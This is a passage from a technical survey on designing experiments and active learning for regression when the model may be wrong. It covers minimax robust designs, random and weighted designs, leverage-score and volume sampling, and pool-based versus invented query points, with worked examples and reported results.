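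In Wiens's version, the integral of r² over the interval is at most τ²/n. Dividing by n keeps bias and variance comparable in size as the experiment grows. A real curve does not flatten when someone buys more labels, so the designer has to reconsider τ for each budget. The solution depends on a single number,

ν = τ²/(σ² + τ²),

which is the weight on bias as opposed to variance. For the curve with c = 0.1 and σ = 1, ν is 0.08 with 50 labels, 0.5 with about 560 and 0.9 with 5,000.

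Huber's solution for the interval is a density, which specifies how closely to space the measurements. For ν near 1 it is uniform, and as ν approaches 0 it approaches a design with half the measurements at each end. For intermediate ν, it is lowest in the middle of the interval and rises towards the ends. At ν = 0.5 it is proportional to x² + 0.325, so the measurements are about four times as dense at the ends as at the centre. The largest possible total error is then 2.31σ²/n, only slightly less than the 2.5σ²/n for a uniform density. Both figures include 0.5σ²/n from the misfit itself.

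If the designer sets ν too low, the resulting density can do worse than the uniform density. With ordinary least squares, the density for ν = 0.5 leaves a squared bias of 0.018c² when the true function is a parabola. At c = 0.1 and σ = 1, it does better than the uniform density up to about 1,580 labels and worse beyond that.

### Why fixed points have no worst-case limit

Huber's solution has to be a density because any design on finitely many points of an interval has an unlimited worst-case error in this setting. Suppose the truth is zero except in narrow strips around the measured points, where it equals h, and let the strips cover a share s of the interval. The average squared departure is about h²s. Hold that at 0.01 and make the strips narrower:

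- if s is 1%, h is 1;
- if s is 0.01%, h is 10;
- if s is 0.0001%, h is 100.

Every label is h plus noise, so the fitted line is the constant h on average. The best line stays close to zero because the strips cover almost none of the interval. The excess error is therefore about h², which grows without limit as h increases, even though the size of the departure stays the same. A thousand evenly spaced points have the same problem as two, because the strips can be placed around all of them. Wiens proved more generally in 1992 that a design has infinite maximum error if it puts any positive share of the measurements on a set of points with zero total length.

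In earlier work, Wiens placed one measurement at each of n quantiles of the minimax density. A response that jumps only at the measured points would defeat this plan, but he dismissed the class of such functions as "unrealistically sparse". Other statisticians disputed the practice, and his 2024 paper adopts Waite and Woods's proposal to choose the points at random.

Randomness helps because the true function cannot depend on the draw. Narrow strips can surround any given set of points, but a point drawn at random from a density will rarely fall in strips fixed beforehand. This protection holds on average over possible draws. For any particular draw, some function would make the points a poor design, but there is no reason to expect it to be the true one.

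Wiens's method, jittering, puts a short interval around each quantile and draws a point from each interval. In simulations with ten points, this gave lower and more stable errors than drawing all ten freely from the same set of intervals. The intervals have to be wide to give much protection against the worst case. By his formula, for ν = 0.5, the largest error is about 2.7σ²/n if the intervals cover half the range and 6.7σ²/n if they cover a tenth. For a uniform density it is lower still, at 2.5σ²/n.

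### Azriel's case for random points

Azriel (2021), in *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators*, also concludes that the points must be random, because the worst-case error is otherwise infinite. Box and Draper found that bias matters more than variance, but Azriel argues that this comes from their use of ordinary least squares, which stays biased under covariate shift. He instead weights each squared gap by one over the density at that point. The bias then becomes negligible compared with the variance as the sample grows, and the uniform density is no longer the best choice.

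His minimax density for a straight line depends on the ratio of the noise variance to the largest average squared departure from a straight line that the experimenter allows for. If the ratio is at most 1, the density is proportional to 1 + 3x², which is four times as high at the ends as in the middle. As the ratio grows, the density approaches one proportional to √(1 + 3x²), which is only twice as high at the ends as in the middle.

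In simulations with 50 labels, Azriel fitted a line to a strongly curved parabola whose average squared departure from a line equalled the noise variance of 1. The excess error, multiplied by the number of labels, was 4.93 for uniform random points and 4.22 for the minimax density, a 14% reduction. For a quadratic fitted to a cubic, the figures were 8.77 and 6.42, a 27% reduction.

Azriel compared only random designs, however. On the same parabola, 50 fixed, evenly spaced points with ordinary least squares would give a figure of 2.00, less than half the minimax density's. Independently drawn points can cluster by chance, and the misfit at those points pulls the line away from the best one. For smooth departures from the model, this adds more error than the randomness prevents. Azriel quotes Huber's warning that a minimax procedure may protect "only against some very unlikely contingency".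 Drawing one point from each of many equal intervals, as in Wiens's stratified sampling, would avoid most of this clustering while keeping the points random.

### A cap on the bias, and labels with outliers

A designer may find it hard to choose ν, since it is an abstract weight. In *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, Wiens (2025) lets the designer cap the worst-case bias and minimise the variance, or cap the variance and minimise the worst-case bias. He proves that the minimax designs already solve both problems, each for a suitable ν. If another design met the same cap on bias with less variance, it would also have a smaller weighted sum of variance and worst-case bias, which is impossible because the minimax design minimises that sum.

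His straight-line example has 40 equally spaced candidate points. Moving from a uniform design to the endpoint design reduces the variance term from 80 to 54 but raises the worst-case bias term from 1 to 20. The bias is finite here because a departure can't be narrower than one candidate point. For the endpoint design, the worst-case bias term equals half the number of candidates, so a grid of 400 points would give 200. Choosing a grid therefore means assuming how abruptly the true function can change. The bias terms are multiples of τ²/n, so a designer who wants to cap the bias in the units of the labels still has to specify τ.

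In *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models*, Hu and Wiens (2026) deal with another fault in the model, labels that are far off because of some error. Experimenters often guard against these with M-estimates, which replace the squared gap with a penalty that grows more slowly for large gaps. Hu and Wiens prove that, for large samples, the minimax designs for least squares are also minimax for M-estimates, apart from a change in ν. With normal noise and a standard family of penalties, ν changes by at most about 0.11. For a line with ten measurements on a grid of 20 points, the designs at the two extremes were the same after rounding to whole measurements.

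The experimenter takes the measurements that an optimal design would repeat at a single point and spreads them over neighbouring points. This gives a cluster near each end for a line, and four clusters, near ±1 and ±0.447, for a cubic. The theory requires noise that is symmetric around the true mean, so it does not cover a faulty instrument that always reads too low.

### Bayesian versions

Bayesian experimenters have recently developed similar methods for adaptive design. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the current probability of each parameter value by the probability of the new label under that value, so one outlying label can rule out the correct value. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* replaces the probability of the label with exp(−ω × loss). The loss can give less weight to labels far from the current prediction, and the learning rate ω sets how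 strongly any label counts. The experimenter also uses the loss to choose the points with the largest expected information gain, so outlying labels count for less in that choice too.

The method assumes that the regression function has the correct form and that only the noise model is wrong, either because there are outliers or because the noise has a different distribution from the assumed one. It would therefore not address the error from fitting a straight line to a curve. In the tests with outliers, 30% to 50% of labels were too low by a random amount. The table gives the maximum mean discrepancy between predicted and true labels, which is zero if their distributions are the same.

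| Task | Standard method | Robust updating, standard choice of points | Robust updating and choice of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, outliers | 0.548 | 0.499 | 0.480 |
| Locating two signal sources, outliers | 0.124 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Drug concentration, outliers | 0.516 | 0.399 | 0.367 |
| Drug concentration, correct model | 0.111 | 0.372 | 0.348 |

Most of the improvement comes from the updating, and a smaller part comes from the choice of points. In the last row, the protection was unnecessary and made the discrepancy three times as large. The root mean squared error fell from 2.70 to 2.47 for the straight line but rose from 1.92 to 3.03 on the drug task with outliers. That measure compares random draws from the predicted and true distributions, so it rises when predictions are wide as well as when their averages are wrong. The experimenter has to choose both the loss and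 ω, and the best ω varied from task to task.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats design as a game, as Huber did. The experimenter chooses how to select points, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the true joint distribution of parameters and labels to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. An unrestricted opponent would make the labels independent of the parameters, and no experiment would be worth running. The opponent is therefore limited to distributions within a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence ρ of the assumed model. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

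The solution again weakens the updating by raising the probability of each label to a power α between 0 and 1, with a smaller α for a larger ρ. The experimenter selects points with a matching measure of information. The opponent may in principle also change the shape of the regression function, as long as the result stays within ρ, but the tests changed only the noise or added variation between groups of subjects.

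In a linear regression with a correct mean but heavier-tailed noise than assumed, the robust design lowered the root mean squared error of the estimated parameters by 4% relative to the standard optimal design, from 0.257 to 0.247. Random points with standard updating gave an error of 0.682, so choosing points well mattered far more than robustness. In a simulated comparison of two versions of a product, the error fell by a third, from 0.106 to 0.071. These are the best results from five values of α, and the best value differed between the two problems.

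The second gain is also less useful than it looks. The robust design assigned all 100 subjects to one version at every reported α up to 0.147, a range that includes the best α. The experimenter would learn nothing new about the other version and would have to rely on the starting distribution. This worked well in the simulation because the true rates were drawn from that same distribution.

### Where the size of the misfit comes from

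Each of these methods requires the experimenter to make a judgement that the theory does not settle. Box and Draper's method needs the degree of the true polynomial and a rough idea of its curvature, Huber's and Wiens's methods need τ, and the Bayesian methods need a loss and a learning rate or a value of α. Abdulsamad and colleagues call α a "subjective" modelling choice, made before any data arrive.

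The experimenter could try to estimate the misfit from a first batch of labels, but this is hard when the misfit is small. With c = 0.1 and σ = 1 again, even 1,000 labels divided equally between −1, 0 and 1 estimate c with a standard error of 0.067, so a typical 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.23. Across that interval, the best two-point design for another 1,000 labels ranges from the ends to about ±0.60, so the first batch would hardly narrow the choice.

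An agnostic learner does not need a bound on how far the truth lies from the class, because its guarantee holds at any distance. Azriel's method needs such a bound only to choose the most efficient density. Its weighted fit converges to the best line under any density that stays above some positive level, even if the bound is wrong.

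## Least squares without the assumption

As Azriel's weighted fit illustrates, least squares doesn't need a correct model if the learner draws points at random from a known density and weights the labels to correct for the uneven sampling, as IWAL does for classifiers. However, the weights also cancel most of the precision that a good design would have gained.

### Why the weighted fit finds the best line

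Let g(x) be the density from which the learner draws its points, divided by the density of the test points. If g(x) = 2, the learner draws points near x twice as often as they occur in testing. Weighted least squares multiplies each squared gap by 1/g(x), so the estimate becomes

θ̂ = (Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ/g(xᵢ))⁻¹ Σ uᵢyᵢ/g(xᵢ).

Write θ* for the coefficients of the best line, and e for the gap y − uᵀθ* between a label and that line. The gap includes both the noise and the misfit r(x). Substituting uᵢᵀθ* + eᵢ for each label gives

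θ̂ = θ* + (Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ/g(xᵢ))⁻¹ Σ uᵢeᵢ/g(xᵢ).

Points near x appear g(x) times as often as in testing, and each has weight 1/g(x), so the two factors cancel. As the number of labels grows, the average of ue/g(x) over the measured points approaches the average of ue over the test distribution. That average is zero because the best line minimises the average squared gap, and the derivatives are zero at a minimum. The estimate therefore approaches θ* whether the true function is a line, a parabola or a step.

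Ordinary least squares leaves out the weights, so its error depends instead on the average of g(x)ue. When the class is misspecified, this average is generally zero only if g(x) is 1 everywhere.

Suppose that the truth is x² and the learner samples each point x at g(x) = (1 + 3x²)/2 times the base rate, which is twice the base rate at the ends of the interval and half at the centre. Ordinary least squares then converges to the constant 7/15, or about 0.47. If each point is weighted by 1/g(x), which is 1/2 at the ends and 2 at the centre, the fit converges to the best line, the constant 1/3.

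No weights can repair the endpoint design, because it has no labels from the interior.

### What the protection costs

For large samples, the excess error of the weighted fit is

(1/n) × the average of ℓ(x)s²(x)/g(x) over the test points.

Here s²(x) is the average of e² at x, and ℓ(x) = uᵀH⁻¹u, where H is again the average of uuᵀ over the test points. ℓ(x) equals the d(x) of a design that samples from the test distribution. For a straight line, it is 1 + 3x². The formula follows from the expression for θ̂, because an error of δ in the coefficients adds δᵀHδ to the excess error. Sugiyama credits the proof to Kanamori and Shimodaira (2003).

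Now suppose the truth is a line and the noise variance is σ² everywhere. With random points, g(x) is 1 and the average of ℓ(x) = 1 + 3x² is 2, so the excess error is 2σ²/n. Leverage-score sampling draws points in proportion to ℓ(x), so g(x) is (1 + 3x²)/2. The ratio ℓ(x)/g(x) is then 2 at every point, and the excess error is again 2σ²/n.

A density g(x) proportional to √ℓ(x) does somewhat better. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it gives the smallest possible average of ℓ(x)/g(x), which is the square of the average of √ℓ(x). The average of √(1 + 3x²) over the interval is 1.380, so the minimum is 1.90. The table compares these schemes with the best fixed designs for a correct model, in units of σ²/n.

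| Choice of points | Fit | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ordinary | 2 | 3 |
| Proportional to ℓ(x) | weighted | 2 | 3 |
| Proportional to √ℓ(x) | weighted | 1.90 | 2.81 |
| Best fixed design | ordinary | 1.33 | 2.13 |

For a straight line, the best weighted scheme saves 5% of the labels, while the endpoint design saves 33%. For a quadratic, the corresponding savings are 6% and 29%. With equal noise, protecting against a wrong model therefore loses most of the design's savings.

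The weights increase the variance because they reduce the influence of labels near the ends, which are the most informative about the slope. If the line were correct, an ordinary fit to the points from leverage-score sampling would have a variance of 1.71σ²/n, and the weighted fit would have 2σ²/n.

Weighting increases the variance much more when the learner imitates the endpoint design more closely. Suppose the learner puts 90% of its measurements in the two outermost strips, which together make up a tenth of the interval, and spreads the rest over the middle. An ordinary fit then has a variance of 1.40σ²/n, while a weighted fit has a variance of 14.7σ²/n because each of the few labels from the middle counts 81 times as much as a label from the ends.

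The protection is still worthwhile once the learner has enough labels. With σ = 1 and a curvature of 0.1, the best weighted scheme starts to outperform the endpoint design at about 129 labels, according to the large-sample formula.

### Choosing the density before labelling

A learner can compare densities without any labels. Sugiyama's method, ALICE, has four steps:

1. Draw a full set of points from each of several candidate densities.
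2. For each set, calculate the average prediction variance that a weighted fit to exactly those points would have, apart from the factor σ².
3. Keep the set with the smallest value and discard the others.
4. Request the labels of that set and fit by weighted least squares.

The calculation in step 2 uses the points the learner actually drew. An earlier method by Wiens averages over all the sets of points a density might produce, so its result is the same whether the drawn set is good or bad.

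Sugiyama tested ALICE on a quadratic fit with 100 labels and a noise standard deviation of 0.3. The true function was a quadratic plus a cubic term of root mean squared size δ that no quadratic could fit. Test points followed a normal distribution, and the candidates were 18 normal densities of different widths. The table gives the mean squared error over 1,000 runs, multiplied by 1,000.

| Misfit δ | Random points, ordinary fit | Variance-minimising density, ordinary fit | ALICE |
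|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.11 | 1.31 | 2.08 |
| 0.005 | 3.14 | 2.53 | 2.10 |
| 0.05 | 6.01 | 124 | 4.61 |

When the class was well-specified, the weights made ALICE less accurate, and the ordinary fit's error was 37% lower. At δ = 0.05, where the misfit was one sixth the size of the noise, the ordinary design's error was 27 times that of ALICE and 20 times that of random points. The wide densities that reduce the ordinary design's variance also place points where the cubic term is large.

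ALICE's gain over random points is much larger here than the 5% in the straight-line example. One reason is that ℓ(x) varies more when test points are normally distributed and the model is quadratic. The large-sample formula then gives 3σ²/n for random points and 2.46σ²/n for the best density, a reduction of 18%. ALICE also benefits from rejecting unlucky draws. Sampling from the best density without that step gave an error of 2.32 when δ was zero, between the errors of ALICE and random sampling.

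ALICE ranks the densities without accounting for the misfit. Sugiyama justifies this for approximately correct models, because the squared bias of the weighted fit is then of order δ²/n, small next to the variance. For a fixed δ, the squared bias and the variance shrink at the same rate, so the ranking leaves out an error that may matter. Sugiyama's 2005 paper accordingly describes the criterion as no longer valid for "totally misspecified models". The fit still converges to the best member of the class, but the chosen density may not be the most efficient.

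### From a known density to a pool of silicon wafers

ALICE requires the density of the test points, which is hard to estimate when each point has many attributes. Sugiyama and Nakajima (2009), in *Pool-based active learning in approximate linear regression*, avoid the problem by drawing from a pool of test points. If the learner draws each pool point with probability proportional to b(x), the right weight is 1/b(x). They set b(x) to ℓ(x) raised to a power λ, with ℓ(x) calculated from the pool, and choose λ by the same variance criterion. A λ of 0 gives random sampling, 1/2 gives the best density from the table above, and 1 gives leverage-score sampling.

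In tests on twelve data sets with 32 attributes per point, the variance-minimising design with an ordinary fit had the lowest error on nine. On the other three it did worse than random sampling, by 15%, 40% and 53%. The weighted method beat random sampling on all twelve, by between 2% and 21%. A user who can check the result afterwards might reasonably choose the ordinary fit, but someone who must rely on a single run has more reason to use the weighted method.

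Sugiyama and Nakajima also applied the method to the manufacture of computer chips. A machine builds a chip by exposing one circuit pattern after another on a silicon wafer, and the wafer must be in the same position each time. The machine finds the position by measuring printed markers, which takes time. It usually measures markers far from the centre because these show the wafer's rotation most clearly, much as the endpoint design measures a slope. But wafers also warp and change with temperature, so a simple model of shift and rotation is not quite right.

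The data came from 220 wafers with 38 markers each. The learner measured 20 markers and predicted the displacement of all 38. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Model | Outer markers | Random markers | Variance-minimising, ordinary fit | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in position | 2.36 | 2.32 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| Quadratic in position | 2.13 | 2.32 | 1.96 | 1.93 |

With the linear model, the outer markers and the variance-minimising design did slightly worse than random markers, as one would expect if the wafers were bent. With the quadratic model, the weighted method's error was 9% lower than with the outer markers, but less than 2% lower than with the ordinary design. Moving from a linear to a quadratic model reduced the weighted method's error by 15%, so in this application a better model helped more than the weights did.

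### When smaller weights are better

Full importance weights can also be a poor choice when labels are few, because a handful of very large weights can make the estimate unstable. In *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models*, Bach studies a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. Bach's algorithm considers several compromises between full importance weights and more even ones. It uses the labels collected so far to estimate the error of each compromise on the test distribution, then keeps the one with the lowest estimate.

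The simulations covered only classification, with points in two dimensions, up to 100 labels and ten repetitions. Selecting each new point for a fit with equal weights worked better than selecting it for a fit with full importance weights. Bach's combined method did better than random sampling, but three common rules for choosing points did worse and converged to the wrong predictor. Bach's error estimate is proved for misspecified models only if the points are independent, and for dependent points only if the model is well-specified. A sequential learner's points are dependent, so the proofs do not cover sequential learning with a misspecified model.

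### Where choosing points still pays

The small gain of 5% depends on noise being equal everywhere. If s²(x) varies, the best density is proportional to √(ℓ(x)s²(x)), and the saving can be much larger. Sabato and Munos, in *Active Regression by Stratification*, compare the average of ℓ(x)s²(x), which determines a passive learner's error, with the square of the average of √(ℓ(x)s²(x)), which determines the error under the best density. This ratio is the largest factor by which a learner can reduce the number of labels. It is 1 if ℓ(x) and the noise are the same at every point, and has no upper limit in general.

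In the straight-line example, suppose the noise standard deviation is 10 in the middle tenth of the interval and 1 elsewhere. The two quantities are then 12.0 and 5.2, so a passive learner needs 2.3 times as many labels. The best density puts more weight on the middle, because averaging reduces noise most where the noise is large.

Misfit has the same effect as noise in this formula. If every label is exactly x², random points give an excess error of 0.229/n, while a well-chosen density can approach 0.138/n, which is 40% less.

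The learner doesn't know s²(x) in advance, because it depends on the labels and on the unknown best line. Sabato and Munos solve this in three stages, for a budget of m labels and a division of the input space into cells:

1. Spend m^(4/5)/2 labels on points from leverage-score sampling and fit a rough predictor.
2. Spend the same number again, divided equally among the cells, to estimate how far labels tend to be from the rough predictor in each cell.
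3. Draw the remaining points more often from cells with large estimates, and fit a new predictor to their weighted labels.

With a budget of 10,000 labels, the first two stages use about 1,600. Sabato and Munos prove that the error approaches the best possible for the chosen cells, without assuming that the class is well-specified. They do assume that labels stay within a certain distance of the best predictor. The final fit combines several least-squares fits to guard against extreme values.

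Convergence to this limit is slow. The leading correction to the error is inversely proportional to the fifth root of the label budget, so 100 times as many labels reduce it by a factor of only about 2.5. In small samples, making a rough estimate of the noise can also use more labels than it saves. In Sugiyama's quadratic test, a two-stage method by Kanamori and Shimodaira used 25 of its 100 labels for such an estimate and did about as well as random sampling.

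Sabato and Munos construct an example in which the gain is large. One case in k is a rare type with noisy labels, and all the others have the label 0, so only about one in k of a passive learner's labels is useful. For large budgets, the active learner's error is smaller by a factor of order k. Real problems may resemble this if a small group of patients or products accounts for most of the uncertainty. The method cannot produce such a gain where errors are spread evenly. Sabato and Munos point out that regression generally needs a number of labels proportional to one over the excess error, whether the learner is active or passive.

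### Labels as arbitrary fixed numbers

Computer scientists have developed a version of the problem that assumes even less. The learner has a pool of N points, each with a fixed label that it can see only on request. The labels may be any numbers, with no assumed noise distribution, and the only randomness is in the learner's choices. The learner must find a line whose total squared error over the pool is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible, where ε is a tolerance, not the noise.

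This version rules out a fixed choice of points. Suppose the learner fits a constant and always requests the labels of the same k points from a pool of N. If those labels are all 1 and the others are all 0, the learner returns the constant 1, and its total error is N − k. The best constant is k/N, with a total error of k(N − k)/N. The learner's error is therefore N/k times the minimum, or 100 times as large with 10 labels from a pool of 1,000. Wiens and Azriel reached a similar conclusion about fixed points on an interval.

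Choosing points at random removes the problem, even with a single label. If the learner picks one point at random and returns its label as the constant, its expected total error is exactly twice the best possible, for any labels and any pool size.

For lines and larger classes, choosing every point with the same probability is not enough. Suppose that 99 points in the pool are at x = 0 and one is at x = 1. Only the last point carries information about the slope, and 20 uniform draws miss it 82% of the time. The learner can detect such points from their leverage scores. The leverage score of point i is

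ℓᵢ = uᵢᵀ(Σ uⱼuⱼᵀ)⁻¹uᵢ,

where the sum runs over the whole pool. It is d(xᵢ)/N for a design that measures every pool point once, so it uses the same inverse matrix as G-optimality. Leverage-score sampling takes d(x) as the pool gives it and draws points in proportion.

Each leverage score is between 0 and 1, and the scores sum to p, the number of parameters. In the example, the point at x = 1 has a score of 1 and each of the others has a score of 1/99. Each draw therefore has a 1/2 chance of picking the point at x = 1, and the chance that 20 draws all miss it is about one in a million.

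### Why the number of labels is about p/ε

Leverage-score sampling did not reduce the average noise variance in the running example, but it does protect against errors in unfavourable places. With g(x) = ℓ(x)/p, the large-sample formula gives an excess error of p/n times the average of s²(x). That average is the best-in-class error, so the excess does not depend on where the noise or misfit is. About p/ε labels therefore bring the total error within a factor 1 + ε of the best.

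With random points, the same average error raises the excess error more if it is concentrated where ℓ(x) is large. For a straight line, ℓ(x) is 4 at the ends, so the excess error can be almost 4/n times the best-in-class error, twice as much as with leverage-score sampling. Sampling with density proportional to √ℓ(x) is in between, at 2.76/n. For polynomials with p parameters, ℓ(x) reaches p² at the ends, so the ratio of worst-case excess error between random and leverage-score sampling grows from 2 for a line to 10 for a polynomial with ten parameters.

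The formula holds only if the sample is large enough to represent every parameter. Chen and Price (2017), in *Active Regression via Linear-Sample Sparsification*, credit earlier work with the full bound for leverage-score sampling, which is of order p log p + p/ε labels. The first term comes from the coupon-collector problem. Suppose the pool consists of p groups of identical points, and each group is the only source of information about one parameter. Independent draws repeat some groups before reaching others, so with 100 groups it takes about 519 draws on average to reach them all.

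Chen and Price remove the logarithm by making each draw depend on the points already chosen, while keeping enough randomness for the error bound to hold for any fixed set of labels. With only on the order of p/ε labels, their algorithm has expected excess error of at most ε times the best-in-class error. They extend the result to new test points from the same distribution as the pool, provided the pool is large enough for a fit to all its labels to work well on new points.

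They also prove that every algorithm needs at least order p/ε labels in the worst case. Their proof uses labels from a correct linear model with independent, normally distributed noise, which is the standard setting of optimal design. Knowing that the model is correct therefore reduces the worst-case number of labels by at most a constant factor, though that can still matter when labels are expensive.

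### Two labels for a line

A learner limited to p labels can use volume sampling, which chooses a set of points jointly, with probability proportional to the determinant of the set's information matrix. For a straight line and two labels, the probability of a pair is proportional to the squared distance between its points. Volume sampling is most likely to choose the pair with the largest determinant, but unlike a D-optimal design, it sometimes chooses others.

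Dereziński and Warmuth (2017), in *Unbiased estimates for linear regression via volume sampling*, prove that an ordinary least-squares fit to p such points has an expected total error of at most p + 1 times the smallest possible, whatever the labels. They also prove that the average fit equals the best fit to the whole pool.

A pool with three points, at −1, 0 and 1, shows both results. Let the labels be 1, 0 and 1, so they lie on the curve x². The best line is the constant 2/3, with a total squared error of 2/3.

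| Pair | Probability | Fitted line | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 4/6 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 and 0 | 1/6 | −x | 4 |
| 0 and 1 | 1/6 | x | 4 |

The expected error is 2, three times the smallest possible. The average of the three lines, weighted by their probabilities, is the constant 2/3. The fit needs no weights because the joint choice of points already makes it unbiased.

Always choosing −1 and 1 would give an error of 1 on this pool, so volume sampling does worse here than the D-optimal design. But volume sampling's factor of p + 1 holds for every set of labels and does not grow with the pool. Dereziński and Warmuth show that no method can guarantee a smaller factor with only p labels.

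Because the fits are unbiased, the learner can average several of them to reduce the error. The excess error of one fit is at most p times the smallest total error, and averaging k independent fits lowers this bound to p/k times the smallest total error. Reaching a tolerance of ε therefore takes p/ε fits of p labels each, or p²/ε labels in total. This is p times as many as Chen and Price's algorithm needs, up to constants. *Leveraged volume sampling for linear regression* (2018) notes that averaging is useful when several computers each fit a part of the data.

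According to Chen and Price, drawing one larger set by standard volume sampling can require labels in proportion to the largest value of ℓ(x), even for a loose tolerance. A reweighted version from the 2018 paper matches leverage-score sampling, which needs on the order of p log p + p/ε labels.

Volume sampling also gives up some precision for its protection when the model is correct. For a pool in general position, Dereziński and Warmuth show that the inverse of the unscaled information matrix from k points is, on average, (N − p + 1)/(k − p + 1) times the inverse for the whole pool. A perfectly representative sample would give a factor of N/k, which is slightly smaller. Volume sampling is therefore no more precise on average than measuring the pool evenly, although it favours widely separated points.

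### When the coefficients have known limits

An experimenter often knows something about the coefficients without knowing that the model is right. Some may have to be positive, or high-order terms may have to be small. *Improved Leverage Score Sampling for Constrained Active Linear Regression* (Gajjar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses such limits to reduce the number of labels needed. The labels are again arbitrary, and the learner is judged against the best predictor that satisfies the limits.

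Their method encloses the permitted coefficients in an ellipsoid with shape matrix Q, and replaces each leverage score with

uᵢᵀ(Σ uⱼuⱼᵀ + λQ)⁻¹uᵢ.

The extra term lowers the scores of points that are mainly informative about tightly limited coefficients. The new scores add up to an effective dimension, which is at most p and replaces p in the bounds. Suppose there are 60 coefficients, the sum of uⱼuⱼᵀ is the identity matrix, and λ is 1. If Q is 0.1 in six loosely limited directions and 10 in the other 54, each loose direction contributes 0.91 and each tight one 0.09. The effective dimension is then about 10 instead of 60.

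The number of labels also depends on the shape of the permitted set. If the set is convex (it contains every point between any two of its members), the number is proportional to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For an arbitrary set, the bound is proportional to 1/ε². Gajjar and colleagues prove that some non-convex sets require on the order of p/ε² labels, even if the learner adapts its requests to earlier labels.

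A single coefficient that must be either +1 or −1 shows why. Suppose the learner predicts this coefficient for every point, and a share 1/2 + ε of the labels are +1 and the rest −1. Predicting +1 has an average squared error of 2 − 4ε, and predicting −1 has 2 + 4ε. Choosing the better one is equivalent to detecting a bias of ε in a coin, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. If the coefficient could be any number, the learner could return the average label and would need only on the order of 1/ε labels. With ε = 0.01, that is roughly 100 labels instead of 10,000.

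For ellipsoids, Gajjar and colleagues prove a lower bound of the effective dimension divided by ε when ε is small enough. This matches the main term of their upper bound in those cases, but they note that for other pools the true requirement may depend on more than the effective dimension.

The first experiment used a pool of 3,000 points and 60 coefficients, with loose limits on six of them. Over 50 trials, sampling with the new scores gave a lower median error than uniform, leverage-score and ridge leverage-score sampling at every sample size. Ridge scores use the same limit in every direction. The set-up favoured the new method because the true coefficients were nonzero only in the six loosely limited directions.

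The second experiment was closer to a practical problem. The learner predicted the temperature at the midpoint of a heated rod from three numbers that describe how well the rod conducts heat. Each label required solving a differential equation. The model was a polynomial with 35 coefficients, with tighter limits on the higher-order terms, and the pool had 2,000 candidate rods. With 35 labels, the new method's median error over 120 trials was 1.243 times the best possible error, compared with 1.330 times for uniform sampling. Uniform sampling was the best of the three older methods at that size, so ordinary leverage scores gave no advantage. The new method's lead over the older methods narrowed as the number of labels grew.

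The user needs no model of the labels. However, they must know roughly how large the best error in the class is to set λ for a guarantee relative to that error. Without such an estimate, Gajjar and colleagues' bound still holds for any λ, but with an additional error proportional to λ.

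## Inventing query points or picking them from existing data

In the heated-rod experiment, the learner chose from a pool of 2,000 candidate rods, although the computer that supplied the labels could have solved the equation for any rod. The second difference between optimal design and agnostic active learning is whether the learner may invent its own points. This is separate from the model assumption, since researchers have combined each source of points with each view of the model.

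### Four combinations

Classical optimal design assumes that the true model belongs to a known class and lets the designer measure at any point. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Near-Optimal Discrete Optimization for Experimental Design*, keep this assumption but require the designer to choose points from a given pool. In one of their examples, a researcher knows the blood pressure and other attributes of many patients, but testing a patient for a certain disease is expensive. The researcher assumes a regression model and wants to choose the k patients whose diagnoses would give the most precise estimates of its coefficients.

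Finding the best k patients exactly is NP-hard for A-, D- and G-optimality, among other criteria, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. Allen-Zhu and colleagues approximate the best set in two steps. They first allow fractional weights, as in approximate design, with no patient's weight above 1. They then round the solution to a set of whole patients, swapping one patient for another until the set's information matrix is nearly as large in every direction as the fractional solution's. The result is within a factor of 1 + 8ε of the best possible set if k is at least 5p/ε². Under this bound, guaranteeing a factor of 1.1 takes 32,000 labels per parameter. Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not try to improve these constants, and some of their experiments use as few as 1.2 labels per parameter.

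A designer fitting a straight line loses little precision by choosing from a large pool. Suppose 1,000 points are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the designer can label 100 of them, each at most once. The best choice is the 50 outermost points on each side, which lie beyond ±0.9. The average prediction variance is then 1.37σ²/n, compared with 1.33σ²/n for measurements at exactly −1 and 1. With a pool of only 200 points, the best 100 extend inward to ±0.5, and the variance rises to 1.57σ²/n.

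Two papers by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma use the opposite combination, dropping the assumption about labels and letting the learner invent points. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) does this for halfspaces, which are classifiers that assign a different label to each side of a flat boundary. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) does it for ReLUs, a standard building block of neural networks. A ReLU is a function that is zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises linearly on the other.

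Both methods are agnostic in a weaker sense than A² or IWAL. The labels may be anything, but the test points must follow a standard normal distribution. The methods also guarantee only that the error is at most a constant times the best-in-class error, plus ε. If the best halfspace is wrong 5% of the time and the constant is 3, the learner's halfspace may be wrong 15% of the time, plus ε. The 2025 paper cites a proof that finding a halfspace with nearly the best-in-class error is computationally hard, even for a learner that may invent points.

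| | The learner invents points | The learner picks from a pool or stream |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumes a well-specified class** | Classical optimal design, such as half the measurements at each end | Design from a fixed pool, as in Allen-Zhu and colleagues |
| **Makes no such assumption** | Halfspaces and ReLUs, as in Diakonikolas and colleagues | A², from Balcan and colleagues, and IWAL, from Beygelzimer and colleagues |

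Sugiyama's ALICE also belongs in the lower left cell, because it can draw query points from any density and its weighted fit finds the best member of a misspecified class.

### Points on a curve

Invented points help much more in some classification problems than in straight-line regression. Wang and Dughmi (2026) explain why in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, using a picture of points on a curve. They assume that labels have no noise and that some classifier in the class labels every point correctly.

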